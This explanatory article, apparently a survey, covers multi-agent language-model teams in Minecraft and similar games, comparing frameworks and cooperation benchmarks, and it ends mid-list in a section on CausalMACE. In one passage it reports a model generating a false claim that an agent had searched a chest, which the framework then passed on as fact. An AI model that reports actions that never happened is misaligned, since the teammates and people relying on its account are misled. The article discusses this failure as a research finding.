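# Teams of language-model agents in shared game worlds: organising cooperation and comparing frameworks

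## What a team of language-model agents in a game world consists of

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software repeatedly describes an environment to it, carries out the action it names and reports the result. Since 2023, researchers have placed several such agents in one simulated world, most often the building game Minecraft, and given them a shared goal, such as cooking a meal, building a house from a blueprint or escaping a series of locked rooms. The researchers study how to divide the work, how much the agents should tell one another, and when a team does better than a single agent.

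### Observing, choosing, seeing the result

Most of these agents follow a pattern called ReAct, for reasoning and acting, which takes its name from *ReAct* (2022), by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. At step $t$ the agent has a context, which is simply the record so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an action. The language model supplies the policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given that record. ReAct extends this older scheme by letting the agent write thoughts as well as take the actions $A$ that the world allows. The set of possible moves becomes $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the set of all texts. A thought does not change the world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, which the model uses to choose its next action.

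A written thought can split a goal into steps, note which steps are done, or revise a plan that has just failed. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an agent playing a text-based household game without written thoughts did not notice that a sink held no pepper shaker and kept acting as if it did.

The context cannot grow forever, and each research group trims it differently. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026), each agent gets a fresh prompt at every step. It contains the rules of the game, what the agent can currently perceive, its last eight observations and actions, messages from teammates, a private scratchpad and the legal moves. The agent must reply with exactly one valid action, and can also include reasoning, a message or new notes. *VillagerAgent* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) limits the loop to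 at most six rounds or 120 seconds for one piece of work, after which the model writes an account of how it went.

### Commands instead of a keyboard

Early research gave Minecraft-playing programs elementary moves like those a human makes with a mouse and keyboard, such as jumping or looking up. These programs needed a lot of specialised training before they could do anything useful. Language models instead call functions, usually from *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library by PrismarineJS. It lets a program join a Minecraft server under a username, as a player would, and then find blocks, walk, dig, craft, open chests and chat. An add-on works out the path to any location.

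Researchers wrap these functions in commands that a model can name directly. VillagerBench, the Minecraft test environment that Dong and colleagues built on Mineflayer, includes "navigateTo", "MineBlock" and "handoverBlock", which passes an item to another player. MINDcraft, the platform that White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) describe in *Collaborating Action by Action*, has 47 commands, including one that gives a named player a certain number of some item. Doing this in plain Mineflayer code takes four steps: find the player, walk over, locate the item in the inventory and drop the right number. A richer command library leaves the model less to work out, so two Minecraft tests can differ a good deal in how much they require the model to do.

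Commands also determine what an agent perceives. These agents mostly receive text rather than pictures, and in MINDcraft they get much of that text only by querying their inventory, nearby blocks and nearby players. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft*, also limit perception by distance, giving each agent its own range. In one sample task, the four ranges run from 10 to 24.

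### Two agents and three sugar canes

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes two Minecraft agents, Alice and Bob, who must make two sheets of paper. Paper takes three sugar canes laid in a row. The row is too wide for the small crafting grid every player carries, so the agents also need a crafting table.

Alice first proposed collecting all the cane while Bob waited. Bob replied that this would leave him idle and suggested that both gather at once, which is faster but creates work that the first plan did not have. With commands like VillagerBench's, Alice might scan for sugar cane within some radius and receive the coordinates of two stalks by a river. Alice walks there and cuts one, and the next observation lists one cane in the inventory. That observation does not show how many canes Bob is carrying, whether there are more stalks beyond the scanning radius, or that Bob ran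 the same scan a moment earlier and is heading for the second stalk. Even if Bob comes into view, Alice cannot tell from his position what he plans to do.

Both agents may walk to the same stalk, in which case the slower one wastes the trip and acts on a description of a block that no longer exists. Or Alice may end up with two canes and Bob with one, and neither can make paper even though the team has everything it needs. In one episode that Chen and colleagues describe, Alice held all the cane and Bob held the crafting table. Alice proposed dropping the cane on the ground for Bob to pick up. That works if Bob comes to the right place and collects it, so even a simple handover depends on both agents agreeing on the item, place and time.

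Larger tasks give agents more ways to interfere with each other. In the cooking and building tasks of White and colleagues, agents may need the same furnace at the same time, find only enough milk for one cake, or both make the rabbit stew. An agent may also tear down a layer of stone that its partner has just laid. These problems have little to do with skill at Minecraft. An agent that cuts cane and crafts paper without a mistake can still spend its time walking to stalks that another agent has already cut.

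A team can assign tasks in two basic ways. One is a central planner, a single model call or agent that decides for the whole team using the observations that every agent sends it. These observations can show at once that Alice has the cane and Bob has the table, but agents that finish early may stand idle until the others have reported and the planner has replied.

In distributed planning, each agent makes its own plan and messages the others to settle shared decisions, such as who brings the crafting table. The agents can plan at the same time, but negotiating takes time, and each agent has to rely on what the others report.

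### Model, base agent and framework

The behaviour of a team of language-model agents in a game world depends on the underlying model, the framework and the base agent. The underlying model is the language model itself, such as GPT-4. The framework, such as VillagerAgent, is the software and prompts around the model that split the goal, assign the work and pass information between agents. The base agent is the part of the framework that carries out one assigned subtask in the game, such as "collect two sugar canes". Statements such as "GPT-4 can do this in Minecraft" and "VillagerAgent can do this in Minecraft" are therefore incomplete, because each names only one of the three.

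Researchers can and do swap individual parts. In AgentVerse, the agents discuss what to do, and then Voyager, an earlier system for a single Minecraft player, acts in the game as the base agent. To compare AgentVerse with their own framework, Dong and colleagues replaced Voyager with the base agent from VillagerBench and used the same version of GPT-4 in both frameworks. They also ran their own framework with two other models.

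| Who ran it | Framework | Base agent | Underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | AgentVerse | Voyager | GPT-4 |
| Dong and colleagues | AgentVerse | VillagerBench's ReAct agent | GPT-4, a later version |
| Dong and colleagues | VillagerAgent | VillagerBench's ReAct agent | GPT-4 (the same later version), Gemini Pro or GLM-4 |

The first two rows have the same framework name but describe different systems, so a score for one does not apply to the other. After swapping the base agent, Dong and colleagues also rewrote AgentVerse's feedback prompt to suit the new one. This was a reasonable way to make the comparison fairer, but it means their AgentVerse is not quite the one that Chen and colleagues published.

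One failure from that comparison shows why it is hard to credit or blame a single part. During AgentVerse's discussion stage, the model generated a false report from Alice that she had already searched a chest. The framework passed this on as fact, and the base agent relied on it to conclude that Alice could hand Bob a bucket, although nobody had collected one. The final score would show only that the task went badly. A better model might not have invented the search, or a framework that checked reports against the inventory might have caught the error.

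Changing the model alone can greatly change a team's score. *COOP²* (2026) reports results for teams of three and of six agents in a multi-agent version of Crafter, a small survival game. Between teams of the same size, the stronger model's score was several times the weaker one's. A score therefore depends on the model, the base agent and the framework together, so frameworks can be compared fairly only when the model and base agent stay the same.

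### Why researchers use games

Yi and colleagues work in Minecraft roughly because testing whether a team of robots can coordinate in a real burning building is dangerous, expensive and hard to repeat. The game server records the position of every block and the contents of every chest, so a program can check a half-finished house against its blueprint without a human judge. Researchers can also start another team on the same map with the same tools. The agents are a team, rather than several models answering separate questions, because they share one space and one stock of materials.

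Minecraft is a three-dimensional world of blocks in which players mine, farm, craft, build and fight. It is attractive as a testbed because the same game can provide a construction site, a kitchen or an escape room, for varying numbers of players. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), which trains models to collaborate, still uses it alongside web and tool-use tasks, and cites its explicit physical state, of which each agent perceives only part.

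Overcooked is much smaller. In the research version, Overcooked-AI, cooks prepare and deliver food in a cramped kitchen, and the layout determines how much they depend on each other. In the Forced Coordination layout, they have to share ingredients across a confined space. The game suits the study of quick handovers, but Dong and colleagues built VillagerBench partly because they found Overcooked too limited in the number of agents and the variety of tasks.

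Craftax-like worlds lie in between. Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game made for research and modelled partly on Minecraft, with exploration, crafting and combat on procedurally generated maps. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) extended it to several players and, in one variant, gave them different roles and the ability to trade. ALEM, which Tessera and colleagues built on that variant, also generates the cooperation requirements. In one episode a rock may need two agents to strike it at the same moment, while in another it may need one agent to start and a second to finish. The researchers can make these requirements stricter without changing the map, which would take considerable work in Minecraft.

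A model's training text may include a game's crafting recipes, in which case success reflects memory as well as planning. Generating new maps and cooperation rules reduces this problem, since an agent cannot have memorised a randomly generated rule.

### From one player to teams

Voyager, released in May 2023, put a single GPT-4 agent into Minecraft, where it wrote code and kept a library of programs for reuse. Later that year, AgentVerse placed several Voyager agents in one shared world and let them discuss their plans. VillagerAgent followed in June 2024 with a planner that tracks which subtasks depend on which, and CausalMACE, another framework for Minecraft teams, came out in 2025. By then much of the effort had moved from building frameworks to building tests. In April 2025, White and colleagues published the MineCollab benchmark, built on MINDcraft, which until recently had been used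 mainly for casual play. *Multi-Agent Craftax* came out in November 2025 for agents trained by trial and error, with a text interface for language models planned but not yet built. ALEM had such an interface by June 2026. The same month, Yi and colleagues released TickingCollabBench, in which lava spreads and blocks vanish whether or not the agents have finished planning. Models have changed faster than the games, and the GPT-4 versions used in AgentVerse and VillagerAgent are now several generations old, so scores from 2023 and 2024 are mainly of historical interest.

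## Choosing a task that needs more than one agent

A single agent can finish many of the tasks that researchers give to teams. Dong and colleagues ran the simplest construction task in VillagerBench six times with each of several team sizes. One, two and four agents placed every block correctly, while eight averaged 67%. The two-agent team's perfect score is not evidence of cooperation, because either agent could have done the job alone.

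Overcooked has the same problem. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen where players can earn a similar reward whether one makes the soup while the other stands idle or the two pass onions to each other. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites a program that won some of its battles in the combat game StarCraft even though it saw neither its allies nor its enemies and chose its moves by the time step alone.

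A suitable task has required cooperation, which means that a group can reach the goal but no single agent can. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) proved in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* that deciding whether a problem has this property is intractable in general. For a large game world, a designer therefore usually has to argue that a task needs a team or test this by experiment.

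### Three reasons for needing a team

A task can need more than one agent because there is too much work for the time allowed. For example, one agent may be unable to mine ninety blocks before lava arrives. With a longer deadline, the task would not need a team. The agents may also never have to interact, since each can mine its own corner of the map. Molinghen and colleagues would not count this as cooperation, because they use the word only for cases where one agent's action lets another continue.

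A task can require cooperation because the agents have different abilities. If only Alice can mine and only Bob can cook, neither can make a stew from raw materials without the other, however long they have. An agent with both abilities could do it alone. In the tool-use task from *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, for example, one agent can inspect the environment and the other can change it, so the first has to report what it finds.

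A task may also need more than one agent because some actions have to happen at the same time. If a door opens only while two pressure plates are held down, one agent cannot stand on both, even with more time or better equipment.

These tasks test different skills. Tasks with heavy workloads test whether a team can divide work without duplicating it. Tasks that spread abilities across agents test whether the agents ask for and hand over the right things, and tasks that require simultaneous actions test timing. A team that divides work well could still be very bad at timing its actions.

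### VillagerBench: building, cooking and escaping

Dong and colleagues designed three kinds of task for VillagerBench, each around a different type of dependency.

In the construction tasks, agents receive a written blueprint that lists the material, orientation and coordinates of every block. They fetch materials from chests and build the structure. The dependencies are spatial, since a block's position affects when an agent can place it, and lower blocks have to come before higher ones. The full design also includes a factory where agents must mine materials, but Dong and colleagues left mining out of their tests because the tasks were already hard enough.

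In the cooking tasks, agents make a cake or a rabbit stew. The stew requires a baked potato, a cooked rabbit, a carrot, a brown mushroom and a bowl, which agents find in containers or obtain by harvesting and hunting. Some steps causally depend on others, since no agent can cook a rabbit until someone has caught one.

The escape rooms test temporal dependencies. Agents read hints on signs and operate switches or plates in the right order, sometimes together and sometimes from separate rooms. A generator combines 18 basic puzzles into longer challenges and checks that they are solvable. Dong and colleagues used 25 of these at five difficulty levels. The default waiting time for simultaneous activations was 30 seconds, so agents did not have to act at the same instant.

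One agent can complete subtasks that depend on each other, such as laying the floor before the wall or catching the rabbit before cooking it. The construction and cooking tasks therefore do not need a team merely because their steps have an order. If every step has to wait for the one before, even a very long task gives a second agent nothing to do. On a harder construction task, extra agents helped somewhat, but no team size came close to finishing. One agent completed 35% of the blueprint, two completed 42% and four completed 47%.

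Researchers can make teamwork necessary by dividing abilities among the agents. Dong and colleagues tested this with three agents on a rabbit stew task. When all three could cook, mine and attack animals, they completed 57% of the task on average. When each had only one of those abilities, the average fell to 37%. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to bottlenecks in which one agent's work depends on another's. The size of the effect is uncertain because each team had only six runs on a single recipe, but a drop is what one would expect.

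### TickingCollabBench: work against a deadline

Yi and colleagues built TickingCollabBench because they thought most Minecraft tests left collaboration optional and gave agents unlimited time. Its three tasks have deadlines and use agents that differ in tools, speed, health or how far they can see.

In "prepare for a crisis", lava, water or snow spreads across the map, and the agents must build a shelter high enough to stand above it. They must identify the danger early because lava burns wooden shelters. An agent with long sight might scout while a fast one collects distant stone. The team succeeds only if every agent survives.

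In "mine vanishing blocks", agents must collect set numbers of several block types and put them in a chest. The blocks appear at random places and vanish after 25 to 40 seconds. Some need an axe and others a pickaxe of a certain quality, so the nearest agent may not have the right tool.

In "raid a boss", the team fights a strong monster that keeps producing weaker ones. Weapons do different amounts of damage to different enemies, and injured agents must stop fighting to fetch health potions from chests.

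Yi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft 250 versions of each task. A program then rejected versions that looked impossible, for instance because no agent had a suitable tool, which left 634 across all tasks.

#### The four difficulty measures

Heterogeneity is the average difference between agents, taken over all pairs $P$ and all attributes $K$:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\;\sum_{k\in K}\delta_k(i,j)$$

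For a number such as speed, the difference $\delta_k$ is the gap between the two agents divided by the largest gap the task settings allow. For a set such as tools, it is one minus the share of items they have in common. Suppose one agent carries only an axe and the other only a pickaxe, and their speeds are 4 and 5 in a task that allows speeds from 3 to 7. The difference is 1 for tools and 0.25 for speed, and the pair's heterogeneity is the average of the two, 0.625. Heterogeneity ranges from 0, for identical agents, to 1.

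Collaboration necessity compares the work with what the best single agent could do in the time:

$$\mathcal{N} = \frac{1}{T_{max}}\,\min_{a\in A}\sum_k \frac{\text{Workload}_k}{\text{Throughput}_{a,k}}$$

Here $T_{max}$ is the time limit, the workload is a number of blocks or of enemy life points, and the throughput is how fast agent $a$ does work of type $k$. If a task requires 90 blocks and the fastest agent takes 2 seconds for each, that agent needs 180 seconds. With a limit of 120 seconds, the necessity is $180/120 = 1.5$. Two such agents would each need 90 seconds, leaving each 30 seconds for walking and planning.

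Dynamicity, $\mathcal{D}$, is the number of changes in the world that the agents did not cause, divided by $T_{max}$. Each appearance or disappearance of a block counts. If 240 such changes happen in 120 seconds, the dynamicity is 2.

Time to failure, $\tau$, is how long the team has before it suffers a loss it cannot undo. In the crisis task this is the time until the flood or lava arrives, and in the mining task it is the shortest lifetime of any block. In the boss task, Yi and colleagues divide the agents' total life points by the damage that newly arrived enemies do per second. Four agents with 40 life points each, facing enemies that do 8 points of damage per second, would have 20 seconds.

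Yi and colleagues also calculated these measures for three earlier Minecraft tests: MineLand, TeamCraft and MineCollab.

| Test and task | Heterogeneity | Necessity | Dynamicity | Time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineLand, combat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 s* |
| MineLand, harvest and build | 0 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| TeamCraft, break | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| TeamCraft, build | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0 | no limit |
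| TeamCraft, farm | 0.39 | 1.13 | 0 | no limit |
| TeamCraft, smelt | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| MineCollab, build | 0 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| MineCollab, cook | 0.43 | 1.87 | 0 | no limit |
| MineCollab, craft | 0.44 | 1.76 | 0 | no limit |
| TickingCollabBench, crisis | 0.78 | 1.11 | 1.79 | 44.0 s |
| TickingCollabBench, mining | 0.72 | 1.42 | 2.98 | 33.3 s |
| TickingCollabBench, boss | 0.31 | 1.39 | 0.38 | 25.4 s |

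*Average over the cases that have a limit.

The new tasks clearly change more while the agents are working, but the cooking and crafting tasks from the earlier MineCollab test need a team more, with the highest necessity in the table.

### What the necessity figure leaves out

The formula leaves out walking and planning, which add to the total time. A necessity above 1 is therefore good evidence that no single agent can finish in time, but a value below 1 is only weak evidence that one can. Suppose the team needs 50 blocks at 2 seconds each, again with a limit of 120 seconds. The necessity is 0.83. But if the blocks lie in five piles, each 30 blocks from the next, walking between them at Minecraft's normal speed adds about 28 seconds, so one agent would need about 128 seconds and miss the limit.

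The measure does not account for actions that must happen at the same time. If two plates must be pressed together for one second, the total work is 2 seconds, which gives a necessity of 0.02 against a limit of 120 seconds. This value implies that one agent could easily do the task, but it is impossible without two.

Yi and colleagues themselves list collaboration in TeamCraft as mandatory, even though two of its four tasks have a necessity of zero. The figures in the table must therefore measure something other than whether one agent could do the task. A necessity of exactly zero probably indicates a task without a deadline, since TeamCraft's agents do have blocks to break. The agents also carry different items, and a ratio of times can easily miss this reason for needing a team.

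In principle, the formula can account for missing tools. An agent that cannot mine a certain block has a throughput of zero for it, so the time it needs is infinite. If every agent lacks at least one necessary tool, the necessity should also be infinite. The averages for TickingCollabBench are all finite, so either at least one agent in each task can handle every target or Yi and colleagues treat missing tools differently.

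Individual tasks can also differ from those averages. GPT-5.1 was instructed to write tasks with a necessity above 1, but the program that filtered its drafts checked only whether a team could succeed. The crisis tasks average 1.11, so some of them may well fall below 1. Anyone using the test should calculate the figure for each task.

A stricter method is to check whether every way of winning involves help. Molinghen and colleagues did this for a small grid game in which lasers block the way. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour, which shields teammates who would otherwise die. The researchers translated each map's rules into logical formulas that a computer can solve, which let them separate maps where agents may help one another from maps where nobody can win without help.

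Molinghen and colleagues tested agents that learn by trial and error, rather than language models, on maps the agents had not seen. On maps that agents could solve without helping each other, the whole team reached the exits in up to 79% of attempts. On maps that required help, the whole team did so in no more than 0.4% of attempts, although individual agents still reached an exit 29% of the time. A score that gave credit for each agent that reached an exit would have made these teams look moderately capable of cooperating, when they almost never managed it.

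The method depends on a small world with exact rules and a limited number of steps. It would be hard to apply to a Minecraft map with thousands of blocks, so single-agent experiments are a practical substitute there. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a test that assembles new tasks from collaboration patterns in existing ones, compares a single agent with four multi-agent systems.

### AgentWorld: different roles and simple commands

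*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spreads abilities across agents. It was released in September 2026 and contains 100 hand-written tasks in a two-dimensional online role-playing game, plus 100 variants that a language model produced from them. Each task has 3 to 20 agents, each with its own role, skills, starting place and items, and allows between 25 and 55 rounds to finish. An agent cannot see what its teammates observe or have done, so it has to find this out through chat.

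In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to produce a magic staff. The staff takes five sticks and a bead, and the wizard starts with the only bead. One log makes four sticks, so the team needs two logs. The lumberjack can cut them and pass them on, but must tell the others where to meet and how many logs to expect. Larger tasks have several such production chains at once. In one, ten agents mine ore and coal, smelt iron and forge weapons.

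Gemini 3 Flash did best on the hand-written tasks, completing 52.0% of them, and DeepSeek R1-70B did worst, with 20.0%. GPT-5 Mini managed 36.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 45.0%. On the variants, which start agents farther apart or ask for more items, no model completed more than 26%. These models are small or older, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Survival tasks were the easiest, while those that Shu and colleagues classed as coordination had an average success rate of 12%.

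Shu and colleagues also gave all the roles and items to one agent, which then solved 28.6% of the tasks. They take this as confirmation that the tasks need several agents. It also suggests that more than a quarter of the tasks needed several agents only because of how the designers had distributed the equipment. The result is harder to interpret for the remaining tasks, because each agent gets one action per round. A lone agent has a tenth of the actions of a team of ten, so it may have run out of rounds.

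The comparison probably used fewer tasks than the headline score. The 28.6% rate matches ten successes in 35 tasks, and Shu and colleagues used a subset of 35 tasks for other comparisons. Gemini's team scored 54.3% on that subset, so the team's advantage is about the same whichever team score is used.

### Does fine control get in the way?

Shu and colleagues chose a simpler game than Minecraft partly because they think cooperative skill is hard to measure there. Minecraft agents have to navigate in three dimensions, place blocks precisely and manage an inventory. If a team fails because one agent cannot get onto a roof, its score doesn't show how well the agents shared the work. AgentWorld therefore has just 13 commands. The attack command finds the target, fights it and collects what it drops, so the model only has to decide what to attack and with whom.

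This is a fair objection to tests that require much precision, but it applies less to the many Minecraft teams that use Mineflayer, where software already works out the path. Removing control also removes some real coordination problems. In AgentWorld the agents act one after another, and each action finishes before the next begins, so two agents can never get in each other's way while moving or arrive a moment too late for a joint action. A robot team would certainly have both problems.

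ALEM, the survival game by Tessera and colleagues, keeps movement in and scores it separately. Agents walk one tile at a time and have to face whatever they want to use. The researchers then report the reward for ordinary achievements apart from the reward for joint ones. They classify joint tasks by the time between the two agents' actions, $\Delta t = |t-t'|$:

- **Long-range** tasks allow a large gap. One agent gathers wood for a pickaxe that another uses much later.
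- **Handovers** allow a short one. A second agent must finish what the first began before a countdown ends.
- **Synchronous** tasks allow none, so the agents must act on the same target in the same step.

Synchronous tasks come in two versions. The hard version strictly requires a team, because it gives no reward unless enough agents act together. The soft version lets an agent try alone for a smaller reward.

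A single parameter, $\alpha$, controls how difficult it is to coordinate. Any agent can attempt any job. Specialists in that job always succeed, and other agents succeed with probability $1-\alpha$, which is 70% at the Easy setting ($\alpha = 0.3$) and 10% at the Hard setting ($\alpha = 0.9$). From Easy to Hard, the longest handover window also shrinks from 17 steps to 6 and more tasks need the whole team, but the number of opportunities to coordinate stays the same.

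Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in teams of copies of the same model. On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available reward for coordination and 13.8% of the ordinary reward. GPT-5.4 came fairly close on ordinary achievements, with 11.8%, but earned only 4.2% for coordination. A single combined score would have hidden most of that difference. Hard synchronous tasks were especially difficult. Gemini earned 18% of the reward for them across all settings, and no other language model earned more than 9%. These percentages are shares of the maximum reward, so they are not comparable with AgentWorld's task completion rates. The tests date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have come out since.

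A further experiment supports accounting for the game's basic difficulty. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the ordinary reward playing alone and 7.3% in a full ALEM team on Hard, in the same underlying world. Part of the drop comes from the rules, since specialisation makes some actions fail that a lone player could do freely. But the lone player's low score shows that much of the difficulty is unrelated to teammates. Separate scores and a single-agent run can reveal this without removing movement from the game.

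### Checks before adopting a task

The most informative way to check whether a task needs a team is to run one agent with the same model and commands as the team. The agent first plays with its normal equipment and time limit, then with everything the team owns, then with only a longer deadline, and finally with both changes. If the game works in rounds, the longer deadline is the usual number of rounds multiplied by the team size, so that the lone agent gets as many actions as the team would.

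| What the single agent needs to succeed | Likely reason for needing a team |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | None; one agent is enough |
| More time | Too much work for the deadline |
| The team's combined tools, items and roles | Abilities spread over the agents |
| Both changes | A mixture of the two |
| It fails even with both | Simultaneous actions, or a task too hard for the model |

Interpreting a failure in the last row requires knowing whether any team can succeed. Yi and colleagues wrote a conventional program that has full knowledge of the world and directs the agents. Shu and colleagues ran trial games with two models and revised each task until only the agents' own mistakes caused failures. If a scripted team succeeds where a lone agent cannot, the task is possible and probably needs a team.

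If a team can earn most of the points without completing the joint part of a task, it is better to report full completions separately. In AgentWorld, Gemini's team met 71.5% of the individual conditions on average but finished only 52.0% of the tasks.

The next step is to check whether one agent can get around the joint action. In ordinary Minecraft, for example, a dropped item can hold down a wooden pressure plate, so one agent could press two plates by dropping something on the first and standing on the second. VillagerBench has escape rooms with oak pressure plates, but agents in those rooms have no command for tossing items, which makes this workaround harder. A designer who adds that command for convenience could make a two-agent puzzle solvable by one agent.

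## Breaking a shared goal into subtasks

To make the rabbit stew from VillagerBench, someone has to find a potato and bake it, catch a rabbit and cook it, make a bowl out of wood, fetch a carrot and a mushroom, and put all five items in one inventory. To share this work, a team needs a list of subtasks and some idea of their order.

A subtask graph records both. An arrow from catching the rabbit to cooking it means that cooking cannot start until the rabbit is caught. The arrows may not form a loop, because no subtask in the loop could ever start. Seven arrows are enough for the stew: one from fetching the potato to baking it, one from catching the rabbit to cooking it, and one from each of the five ingredients to the final step. No arrow connects the potato with the rabbit, so two agents can work on them at the same time.

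If a plan omits a dependency between subtasks, an agent may reach the furnace with no rabbit to cook. If it includes an unnecessary dependency, an agent waits for something it does not need. The frameworks differ mainly in how they determine the dependencies and how they catch these two mistakes.

### AgentVerse: discussion in rounds

AgentVerse uses a loop of four stages instead of a graph. Chen and colleagues modelled the loop on how people solve a problem as a group. In recruitment, a model call selects the team's experts. In discussion, the agents agree on what to do, and in execution they do it. In evaluation, a model or a person compares the result with the goal and writes feedback for the next round.

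The discussion can be horizontal or vertical. In a horizontal discussion, every agent $m$ makes a proposal $a_m$, and the framework merges the proposals into a group decision, for example by summarising them:

$$A = f(\{a_m\})$$

In a vertical discussion, one agent drafts a plan $a_0$ for everyone and the others only review it. The drafter revises the plan until the reviewers agree or the number of revisions reaches a limit, and the last version, $a_k$, is the decision. Chen and colleagues prefer this form for tasks with a single answer, such as a maths problem. For the stew, Alice would write the whole plan, and if Bob objected that it left out the bowl, she would add one.

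In Minecraft they chose horizontal discussion, because each player needs a plan of its own. With three agents and the stew, a round would go roughly like this:

1. The framework skips recruitment and tells every agent that it is an experienced Minecraft player.
2. The agents speak in a fixed order. Alice offers to catch and cook the rabbit, Bob takes the potato and the bowl, and Charlie takes the carrot and the mushroom. An agent that thinks the group has agreed ends its message with a special marker.
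3. A separate model call reads the whole conversation and writes out one assignment for each agent.
4. Each agent, which is a copy of Voyager, splits its assignment into smaller steps and tries them one after another.
5. Execution ends once an agent has finished its assignment or all of them have used up five attempts.
6. The framework passes every agent's inventory, with its completed and failed steps, to the next discussion.

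AgentVerse splits the goal twice, first between the agents and then within each agent's share. If an agent is assigned to kill three cows, for example, Voyager might plan to collect wood and make planks, a stick, a crafting table and a sword before attacking a cow. Each agent writes its list alone and no step compares the lists, so if Alice and Bob both need a furnace, both may plan to build one.

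The repeated rounds make up for some of this. If no agent takes on the mushroom, the inventories will show after one round that it is missing. Chen and colleagues saw a similar repair outside Minecraft, when they asked agents to explain a number game, program a solution and suggest similar games. The agents forgot the similar games at first, and the evaluation stage caught the omission. AgentVerse teams completed nine of ten such requests, each needing at least two tools, while a single ReAct agent completed three. But the teams had more agents, a discussion and an evaluation stage, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. For Minecraft, Chen and colleagues describe episodes but give no scores.

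Discussion can also make a plan worse. On maths problems, GPT-3.5 agents sometimes gave up a correct answer after a teammate mistakenly criticised it, and these cases accounted for about a tenth of the errors. GPT-4 agents did not do this, so the problem may matter little with current models. The invented chest search described earlier was a different problem, which did occur with GPT-4.

### VillagerAgent: from a list to a graph

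VillagerAgent replaces the conversation with a central planner. Its task decomposer is a model call that receives the goal $T_g$, a summary of the relevant surroundings $E$, the states of all agents $\mathbb{S}$ and the existing subtasks $\mathbb{N}$. It returns new subtasks, which the framework adds to the old ones:

$$\mathbb{N}' = \mathrm{TD}(E, T_g, \mathbb{S}, \mathbb{N}), \qquad \mathbb{N} \leftarrow \mathbb{N} \cup \mathbb{N}'$$

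The answer comes in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each subtask has a number, a description, milestones, pointers to the relevant part of the task documents, the numbers of any subtasks that must come first, and the names of suitable agents.

A short program then turns this list into a graph. It goes through the subtasks in order and applies two rules:

- If a subtask names its predecessors, draw an arrow from each of them.
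- If it names none, give it the same predecessors as the subtask just before it in the list.

Dong and colleagues justify the second rule on the grounds that a language model writes its list from beginning to end, so a later subtask will usually either depend on earlier ones or run alongside them. The rule works well for some buildings. Suppose the list is "lay the floor", "build the left wall, after the floor" and "build the right wall". The list omits that the right wall also needs the floor, and the rule correctly adds this dependency.

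It works less well for the stew. Suppose the model returns the eight subtasks below, with every necessary arrow stated correctly.

| Subtask, in list order | Predecessors the model named | Predecessors the rule adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a potato | none | none |
| Bake the potato | fetch a potato | none |
| Catch a rabbit | none | **fetch a potato** |
| Cook the rabbit | catch a rabbit | none |
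| Make a bowl | none | **catch a rabbit** |
| Fetch a carrot | none | possibly **catch a rabbit** |
| Fetch a mushroom | none | possibly **catch a rabbit** |
| Combine everything | the five ingredients | none |

Catching a rabbit has no prerequisites, but because it follows "bake the potato" in the list, it inherits the requirement that an agent first have a potato. If fetching the potato takes 20 seconds and catching the rabbit takes 60, no agent can start making the bowl for 80 seconds, although one could have started immediately.

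The published pseudocode doesn't specify a detail that determines whether the carrot and mushroom subtasks can start. The subtask before the carrot is the bowl, for which the model listed no predecessor. If the program uses only the predecessors the model listed, the carrot inherits none and can start. If it uses the arrows already in the graph, the carrot inherits the rabbit as a predecessor from the bowl, and the mushroom inherits it from the carrot. Fetching the potato would then be the only subtask that any agent could start.

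The program cannot distinguish a subtask that needs nothing from one whose needs the model left out, because both have an empty field. Listing the potato, rabbit, bowl, carrot and mushroom before any cooking would avoid all the false arrows, because the first subtask would have no predecessors to pass on. A safer format would require the model to write "none" when a subtask needs nothing.

To find the subtasks that can start, the framework looks at every subtask that has not yet been carried out, the set $U$, and keeps those whose predecessors $P(N_i)$ all belong to the set $S$ of successfully completed ones:

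$$R = \{N_i \in U : P(N_i) \subseteq S\}$$

The agent controller, another part of the framework, then matches these subtasks with agents. A failed subtask never enters $S$. If the rabbit escapes, cooking it stays blocked until the decomposer plans again, so the next prompt lists which earlier subtasks succeeded and which failed.

In practice the planner rarely divides up the whole stew at once, because its prompt instructs it not to plan far ahead and to give no more subtasks than there are agents. A team of three would get at most three subtasks, perhaps only the first three rows of the table. Those rows already contain the false wait, with one agent walking to the potato while the other two have nothing to do. Under this cap, any arrow within a batch leaves fewer subtasks ready than there are agents, so at least one agent has to wait or share a subtask. The prompt does call for independent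 subtasks, partly because the agents cannot talk to one another, and a model that followed this instruction strictly would draw hardly any arrows within a batch.

### CausalMACE: questioning each arrow

Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CausalMACE*, objected to planning in small batches because a team can drift from its goal after several rounds. Their planner prompts the model to list all the subtasks at the start. For each subtask, it then gives the model a list of game rules and prompts it to identify which other subtasks must come first. For construction, the rules require an agent to take an item from a container before using it, equip an item before placing it, and place lower blocks before higher ones.

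The resulting graph can still contain false arrows, because the model also draws on what it remembers from training. It may have read many recipes that begin with the potatoes, and conclude that the potato must come before the rabbit. Chai and colleagues therefore test whether each arrow really follows from the rules:

1. Take one rule and have the model write its opposite. "You must have a block before you place it" becomes "You can place a block even if you do not have it".
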